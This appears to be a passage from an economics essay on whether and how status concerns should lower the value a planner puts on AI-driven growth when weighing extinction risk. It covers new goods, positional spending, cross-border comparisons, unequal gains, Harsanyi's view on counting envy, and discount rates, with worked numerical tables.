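A worldwide estimate of α should also weight people equally, not by how much they spend, because with logarithmic utility a 10 percent raise is worth the same to everyone before the correction for status. Suppose the richest fifth of the world's people do 60 percent of the spending and have a status share of 0.4, while everyone else has a share of 0.1. The average share is 0.28 when weighted by spending and 0.16 when each person counts equally. A planner who relied on surveys from rich countries would then discount worldwide growth too heavily. But if most of the extra income from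 AI went to people who are already rich, it would be better to use the higher share.

### New kinds of goods

Jones's models treat consumption as a single quantity. Trammell argues in *New Products and Long Term Welfare* that this misses much of what growth provides, because no amount of the old goods can replace some of the new ones. He imagines a medieval society that consumes nothing but horses. More horses would make its people better off only up to a limit, and a middle-class American today may already be better off than that.

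Someone who owned a million horses while others owned one would also enjoy high status. To exclude the effect of status, Trammell gives everyone in the old society more horses and compares people of the same rank in the two societies. A planner should measure the benefit of growth in the same way, so there is no need to deduct α again from the difference Trammell finds.

At γ = 2, Trammell's utility function becomes

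L × (1 − L/C),

where L is the number of different kinds of goods and C is total consumption. With 10 kinds and a total consumption of 100, utility is 9. Unlimited amounts of the same 10 kinds would raise it only to 10, but doubling both the number of kinds and total consumption would raise it to 18.

If AI brought new kinds of goods, it could therefore raise the ceiling that keeps Jones's cutoffs low. With infinite consumption and γ = 2, raising the ceiling from 7 to 8 would raise the cutoff from 7.1 to 19 percent. The increase would be smaller if people would eventually have invented some of these goods without AI.

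Some new products do not raise the ceiling. Trammell's example is a loaf of bread twice the usual size, which offers nothing that two ordinary loaves do not. A car that people want mainly because it outdoes last year's model may also add little, and its status share could be close to 1. A telephone is the opposite, since it becomes more useful when other people have one too.

New goods could also explain some of the evidence on curvature. People tend to avoid risk as if γ were high, but they save for a richer future as if it were low. Status could explain this gap, because keeping up will cost more once everyone else is richer. New goods could too, because there will be more worth buying. The gap is therefore not clear evidence that status makes social γ lower than individual γ.

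### What stays scarce

Hirsch predicted that growth would draw people's attention toward scarce goods. But according to a result that Brekke and Howarth cite, the share of spending on positional goods rises with income only if the elasticity of substitution between positional and ordinary goods is below 1.

This elasticity measures how readily people replace one kind of good with another when prices change. Suppose seaside homes become 10 percent more expensive relative to other goods. If the elasticity is 0.5, people buy about 5 percent fewer of them relative to other goods, so they spend a larger share of their income on seaside homes. If it is 2, they buy nearly 20 percent fewer and spend a smaller share.

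In the table, people initially spend 20 percent of their income on goods in fixed supply, and ordinary goods then become 10 or 100 times as plentiful.

| Elasticity of substitution | Share spent on scarce goods, 10 times as many ordinary goods | Share spent on scarce goods, 100 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 96% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 7% | 2% |

If AI makes ordinary goods nearly free, how people spend their income will depend on the elasticity of substitution between those goods and scarce ones such as land, rank and other people's attention. If the elasticity is below 1, people will spend most of their income competing for the scarce goods. If it is above 1, ordinary goods are good enough substitutes that the competition fades. Brekke and Howarth also point out that people can define new areas in which to excel, so even the supply of distinction is not completely fixed.

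In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) gives about a one-in-three chance that some good in fixed supply will permanently limit economic growth before AI has raised it more than tenfold. His candidates include natural beaches, historical artifacts, uncongested travel routes and "the human touch." He thinks new goods could also hold growth down, even while making people much better off. In one of his examples, the food supply grows by 5 percent a year until someone invents string quartets, whose supply grows by only 1 percent. As people shift their spending to quartets, measured growth falls toward 1 percent, although nobody has less of anything.

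Growth falls in this example because economists weight each good's growth by its share of spending, and goods in fixed supply count as having zero growth. If those goods account for 71 percent of spending, ordinary goods must grow by 35 percent a year to produce overall growth of 10 percent. If they account for 96 percent, ordinary goods must grow by 260 percent.

A growth rate calculated this way already accounts for the fixed supply of beach, so raising α for the same reason would count the scarcity twice. The correction for status is needed for goods such as larger cars. Companies can keep producing these goods, and growth statistics count every improvement in them in full, but people want them partly because they are larger than other people's.

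Measuring gains by their share of spending can also make people look worse off than they are. Anyone can now read *The Canterbury Tales* online for free, so the book accounts for almost no spending, but readers still enjoy it. If food, energy and medicine cost almost nothing, people might spend nearly all their money competing for beaches and antiques and still be much better off than they are today.

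### Leisure and the demand for human work

Competition for status could keep people in work even after machines can do their jobs more cheaply. If machines could make any object for free, owning objects would no longer set anyone apart, but other people's time would still be limited. Some customers already pay more for furniture or clothes because a person made them by hand.

Demand for human services would help people who depend on wages, and many customers would value a human teacher or nurse for reasons unrelated to status. But if people worked mainly to buy one another's time as a mark of rank, they would give up leisure without raising their average rank. The value of leisure depends less on what others have than the value of income does, so extra free time from AI is mostly still a gain after status is subtracted, though people may not take it.

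In Hart's model, working hours stop falling once people are rich, because households keep working to buy status goods even though everyone else buys more of them too. With the best taxes on status goods and pollution, working hours instead fall toward zero, while consumption of ordinary goods keeps growing.

Hart finds some support for the model in data from the G7 countries, where hours per working-age adult fell more slowly as incomes rose. In the United States, living space per person in new houses almost doubled between 1973 and 2015. But Hart notes that other economists think the data on hours show a steady decline, and that people may want larger houses simply because they like the space.

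### The post-growth argument

Post-growth economists reject economic growth as a goal for rich countries. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that an economy built around growth makes advanced AI more dangerous. Much of their case concerns competition between companies and damage to the environment, and that part doesn't depend on status. They come closest to the argument about status when they claim that extra income adds little to well-being once people have met their needs, and that advertising shapes many wants. They fear that very cheap goods could lead to "hyper-materialism," and they want communities to decide together how much is enough.

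A high status share, α, would support part of this argument. If people buy larger cars only because others do, they would lose little by agreeing to stop. But growth in rich countries would be worthless on these grounds only if α were close to 1. In the working range of 0.2 to 0.5, a small rise in everyone's income keeps at least half its value.

A general limit on growth could also hold back gains that have little to do with status. O'Neill and colleagues think AI could bring medical breakthroughs, and they want it to help the billions of people who cannot meet their basic needs. They favor specialized AI tools for scientific research, which might provide some of those gains without the dangers of more autonomous systems.

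Hart's tax on status goods is a narrower remedy, since it discourages competition for status while letting other consumption grow. But a government would have trouble deciding what to tax, because a house can be both a comfortable home and a way to impress the neighbors.

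## Whether status really cancels, and whether it should count

A government that taxes status goods assumes that someone who buys a house to impress the neighbors gains at their expense. The correction to the growth model rests on a similar claim, that when one person gains standing, others lose the same amount. That claim could be false. Even if it is true, a planner might think, on moral grounds, that neither the gains nor the losses should count.

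### When all incomes rise by the same percentage

The status part of shared growth cancels as long as people's total satisfaction from standing stays the same when all incomes rise together, which is a weaker condition than "zero-sum." Suppose half the workers in an office take pride in their pay and the other half in their singing. Most of them could feel ahead in the thing they care about, so the total would be positive. But if a general pay raise leaves that total unchanged, the status part of each raise still cancels, and growth keeps only 1 − α of its value.

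The correction shrinks if growth helps people find new ways to excel, as Brekke and Howarth thought possible. If α is 0.4 and new sources of pride make up for a quarter of the status value that cancels, the planner should deduct 30 percent instead of 40. AI could also make the correction larger. A translator whom colleagues admire may lose that standing once machines translate better, without anyone else gaining it.

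People may also compare themselves only with those who have more, as the pay-disclosure experiment by Card and colleagues suggested. Total satisfaction from standing would then be negative, but an equal percentage raise would still leave it unchanged, because everyone would be behind by the same proportion as before. The average α would be lower, so if α is 0.4 for the half of people who are behind and zero for the rest, the planner should deduct only 20 percent. The deduction should be larger if people mind the gap in dollars, because doubling all incomes turns a $20,000 gap into a $40,000 one.

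The correction vanishes for any part of α that is really habituation, a comparison with one's own past income.

Whom people compare themselves with matters less. *Who Compares to Whom?* (Clark and Senik, 2009) used a survey of about 19,000 workers in 18 European countries. Asked whose income they would be most likely to compare with their own, 36 percent named colleagues and 15 percent friends, while 36 percent said they did not compare. Under the ratio form, comparing with a colleague, a friend or the national average gives the same result if their incomes all grow at the same rate. People who don't compare do affect the result. If their α is really zero and everyone else's is 0.5, the average is 0.32. But some people may compare without noticing or admitting it.

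Clark and Senik also found that workers who attached more importance to comparing incomes were less happy on average, as we would expect if most comparisons are upward. Another possible explanation is that unhappy people compare more.

### Comparisons across borders

A country that grows alone keeps some of the status value of growth if its citizens compare themselves with foreigners. Aronsson and colleagues cite evidence that life satisfaction is lower in countries further behind the richest country in their region, and that this link has strengthened over time.

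Their model divides the reference level into a home part, with share h, and a foreign part. A national government that respects its citizens' concern for status treats foreign consumption as fixed, so it values a small rise in everyone's consumption at 1 − hα times what the same rise would be worth to one person alone. A world planner uses 1 − α. If α is 0.4 and three-quarters of the comparison is with people at home, the national government deducts 30 percent and the world planner deducts 40 percent.

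Aronsson and colleagues apply this to the choice between consuming and saving. When people care about both relative consumption and relative wealth, governments that each do the best for their own citizens generally miss the best outcome for the world. But if people don't care about wealth for its own sake and α is constant, comparisons don't distort saving. Someone who saves falls behind today and gets ahead later, and the two effects balance. Risking extinction for growth is different, because people would be risking their lives, which they mostly don't compare with other people's, to gain consumption, which they do compare.

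Suppose two identical countries each consider an AI that would add 10 percent to their own growth and endanger people in both. With v at 6, each country would accept a yearly risk of up to 1.17 percent from its own AI if it decided alone, but only 0.5 percent from each AI if they decided together. Most of this gap comes from the danger that each country imposes on the other. If people compared themselves only with compatriots, the limit would be 1 percent for a country deciding alone and 0.5 percent per AI for the two deciding together. Foreign comparisons make a race between countries somewhat worse, but the race would be dangerous even without them.

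### When only a tenth of people gain

The growth models assume that AI raises everyone's consumption at the same rate. Suppose instead that everyone starts out equal, and AI doubles the consumption of a tenth of people and leaves the rest unchanged. Average consumption rises by 10 percent. With logarithmic utility, the ratio form and α = 0.3, each person's utility changes by

ln(own consumption) − 0.3 × ln(average consumption),

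with both measured in multiples of the starting level.

People in the other nine-tenths can buy exactly what they could before, but each loses 0.3 × ln 1.1, or 0.0286 units, because the average has risen. Each winner gains ln 2 − 0.0286, or 0.6646 units. The average change is

0.1 × 0.6646 − 0.9 × 0.0286 = 0.0407.

If everyone's consumption had risen by 10 percent instead, average utility would have risen by 0.7 × ln 1.1, or 0.0667.

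The difference between 0.0667 and 0.0407 comes from the ordinary effect of inequality, not from lost standing. A dollar adds less to a rich person's utility than to a poor person's, which *Optimal Taxation and Other-Regarding Preferences* (Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman, 2023) lists among the conventional reasons for redistribution. Without status, equal growth would be worth 0.0953 and unequal growth 0.0693, so the difference would still be 0.0260. Status subtracts 0.0286 in both cases because the average rises by 10 percent in both. That is 30 percent of the gain from equal growth and 41 percent of the smaller gain from unequal growth.

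The table adds a larger jump, in which the consumption of the lucky tenth rises elevenfold and the average doubles.

| Change in average utility | A tenth's consumption doubles | A tenth's consumption rises elevenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Equal growth of the same total, no status | 0.095 | 0.693 |
| Equal growth of the same total, α = 0.3 | 0.067 | 0.485 |
| Only a tenth gain, no status | 0.069 | 0.240 |
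| Only a tenth gain, α = 0.3 | 0.041 | 0.032 |
| Only a tenth gain, α = 0.3, rich and poor compare only among themselves | 0.049 | 0.168 |
| Only a tenth gain, α = 0.3, nobody enjoys being ahead | 0.023 | −0.019 |

For the larger jump, status removes 87 percent of the gain. If utility today is 6 and the change is permanent, a planner would accept a one-time extinction risk of 7.5 percent to double everyone's consumption, but only 0.5 percent to reach the same total consumption by making a tenth of people eleven times as rich. That tenth would accept a risk of 27 percent, while everyone else would be better off without AI even if it were perfectly safe.

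The last two rows show that the reference group and the direction of comparison matter much more when growth is unequal. If the rich and the poor compare only among themselves, nobody's standing changes, and a much larger gain remains. Clark and Senik found some evidence that people compare themselves most with those they meet most often. If so, the loss of standing would be smaller when the people who gain most live and work apart from everyone else, and larger when they are colleagues and neighbors.

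### Should a planner count status?

Under welfarism, the usual approach in economics, a planner judges outcomes by how well they satisfy people's preferences, whether or not those preferences are admirable. The planner therefore counts the misery someone feels because a neighbor got rich.

The economist John Harsanyi disagreed, arguing in a chapter of *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982) that a planner should exclude "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice." He reasoned that utilitarians want to satisfy other people's preferences out of goodwill, and that goodwill toward one person cannot create a duty to help that person hurt another. In his view, an envious person still belongs to the moral community, but their hostile preferences should not count.

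The lucky tenth are a hard case for welfarism. If their consumption rose more than about 16-fold and everyone else's stayed the same, average utility in the example would fall. A planner who counted status would reject the gain even if it carried no risk and took no goods from anyone. Harsanyi would presumably object that this lets people block a gain to others out of envy.

But not everyone who minds falling behind is envious. Aronsson and colleagues mention Robert Frank's argument that families may have to keep up with local spending to live near good schools. In a later paper, *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi included social status among the things people really want, alongside money, success and love. He also rejected preferences that people pretend to have because they think them fashionable, which might rule out some luxury purchases. So even his view does not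 clearly exclude all of α.

In their introduction to the 1982 book, Sen and Williams discuss a different reason for giving some preferences less weight. A person's wish not to read a certain book may deserve more weight than their stronger wish that somebody else not read it, because only the first concerns their own life. This principle is hard to apply to status, because wanting a car as good as the neighbor's is partly a wish about one's own car and partly about the neighbor's.

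#### Why excluding status still leaves a correction

A planner who thinks status should not count cannot simply go back to Jones's original rule, because Jones's measure of what a dollar is worth comes from people's own choices, which include their desire for status. Suppose a worker takes a more dangerous job for an extra $1,000 a year, and 40 percent of the value of that money is higher status. The planner has to subtract that 40 percent, leaving $600 worth of ordinary benefit.

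When everyone's income rises equally, both planners therefore multiply the value of growth by 1 − α. The welfarist does this because one person's gain in standing is another's loss, and Harsanyi's planner because gains in standing should not count. An economist who ignores the losses but still uses workers' unadjusted choices follows neither view.

The two planners can disagree when growth is unequal. If a tenth of people become twice as rich, the welfarist counts a gain of 0.041, while the planner who excludes status counts 0.7 × 0.0693, or 0.049. For the elevenfold rise, the welfarist counts 0.032 and the other planner 0.168. The higher figures match those in the table for people who compare only within their own group, because changes in standing drop out of both calculations.

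#### Different reasons for similar taxes

Economists have found the same agreement in tax policy. *Paternalism against Veblen* (Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman, 2018) compares a welfarist government, which respects people's preferences about relative consumption, with a paternalist one, which wants people to behave as if they did not care about standing. The welfarist government usually raises marginal income tax rates, the tax on an extra dollar of earnings, because people who earn and spend more lower everyone else's standing. The two governments' rules for the best marginal tax rates are often very similar and in several cases identical. In simulations, their tax levels and overall redistribution are often similar too.

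An earlier version, Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman (2017), finds an exact match when people compare themselves with the average and all have the same α, and the government can redistribute without the usual limits on what it knows about people's earning ability. The 2014 version finds another match when people compare themselves only with others of their own type. In both cases, some differences remain once the government faces realistic limits. Even when the tax rules are identical, tax bills can differ, because the rules depend on what people earn and consume, and the two governments may want different distributions of income.

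*Charity, Status, and Optimal Taxation* (Aronsson, Johansson-Stenman and Wendner, 2019) gets similar results in a model where people also seek status by giving to charity. The main exception is that a government has a stronger reason to tax donations if it disregards even the warm feeling people get from giving.

Whether status should count matters more when people compare themselves with foreigners. A national government that respects status counts its citizens' rise over foreigners as a real benefit and uses 1 − hα, while one that excludes status uses 1 − α wherever the comparison group lives. In the model of Aronsson and colleagues, governments that ignore status therefore reach the best outcome for the world without cooperating, and governments that respect it usually do not. That result concerns consumption and saving, and countries whose governments ignore status could still impose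 extinction risk on one another.

### A planner who cares about the distant future

Someone who gives great weight to future generations might object that the correction hardly matters, because extinction would destroy an enormous future. Compared with that loss, the difference between counting an extra dollar today at full value and at 70 percent is tiny.

This objection is right if AI mainly brings forward gains that people would eventually get anyway. The next table gives the risk cutoff at several effective discount rates for Jones's single gamble, in which AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent forever. At a discount rate of 0.1 percent, a good year about 700 years from now counts half as much as one today.

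| | r = 2% | r = 0.5% | r = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social γ = 2, α = 0 | 4.9% | 2.2% | 0.54% |
| Social γ = 2, α = 0.3 | 3.5% | 1.6% | 0.39% |
| Logarithmic utility, α = 0 | 36% | 62% | 75% |
| Logarithmic utility, α = 0.3 | 29% | 56% | 74% |

At a social γ of 2, people approach the same ceiling on utility with or without AI, so faster growth improves only a small part of a very long future, and a patient planner accepts almost no risk. Status still lowers the cutoff for acceptable risk by more than a quarter, from 0.54 to 0.39 percent, but this changes the decision only if the risk from AI lies between those two figures.

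With logarithmic utility, the correction also fades as the discount rate approaches zero, but the planner accepts very large risks. Utility has no ceiling, so the advantage of 10 percent growth over 2 percent keeps increasing forever, and a lower discount rate gives more weight to that distant advantage. The cutoff therefore approaches 80 percent whatever the status share is. This result depends on 10 percent growth lasting for many centuries. If growth with and without AI eventually led to the same standard of living, a patient planner would again accept very little risk.

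The objection fails in Jones's simpler model, where people keep their higher consumption forever and would never get it without AI. The discount rate cancels out of the stopping rule, so with a status share of 0.4 the planner halts AI in the main case, however much the planner cares about future generations.

The objection mostly holds for the choice between starting now and waiting a year, because status changes the required gain in survival by only a few thousandths of a percentage point. At a discount rate of 0.1 percent and a social γ of 2, the delay is worthwhile if it saves the world in at least 1 case in 8,800 without status (α = 0), or 1 in 12,000 with it (α = 0.3). With logarithmic utility, the required gain is about 0.075 percent without status and 0.074 percent with it.
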